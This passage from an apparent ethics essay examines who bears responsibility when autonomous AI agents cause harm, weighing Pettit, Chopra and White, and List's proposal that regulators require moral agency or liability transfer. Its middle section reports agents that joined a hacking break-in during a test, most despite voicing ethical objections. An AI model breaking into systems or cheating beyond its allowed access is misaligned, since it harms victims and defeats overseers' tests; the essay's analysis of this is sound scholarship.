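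Pettit's argument about making groups fit to be responsible doesn't help much here either. The board had no shareholders who could reform it, and most of the agents had stopped running before anyone could reproach them. Bhargava and Velasquez quote the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who suggest that punishing one artificial agent might educate others, if they were intelligent enough. Developers can train later models not to do what these ones did, but that looks more like Strawson's objective attitude than like blame.

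### List's proposal for regulators

To settle some of this before any harm occurs, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement to transfer liability for what they do. He treats the transfer mainly as a backup, and a regulator could also require both.

The attack suggests that the first condition would be hard to check. Several agents could say why the break-in was wrong, and one refused to join it, but their scruples rarely changed what they did. An examiner who asked them about the ethics of hacking might have passed them. A regulator would also have to test how a system behaves when its task is impossible and its peers are cheating. List's condition would need to cover tests as well as normal use, because this harm happened during a test.

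Transferring liability is easier. The hospital could agree in advance to pay for any harm the discharge system causes, whether or not its managers were careless. The old woman would get her money without her lawyers having to show that the system, an engineer or anyone else was to blame. Even after an insurer paid, her daughter might still want somebody to admit that her mother's fear should have counted.
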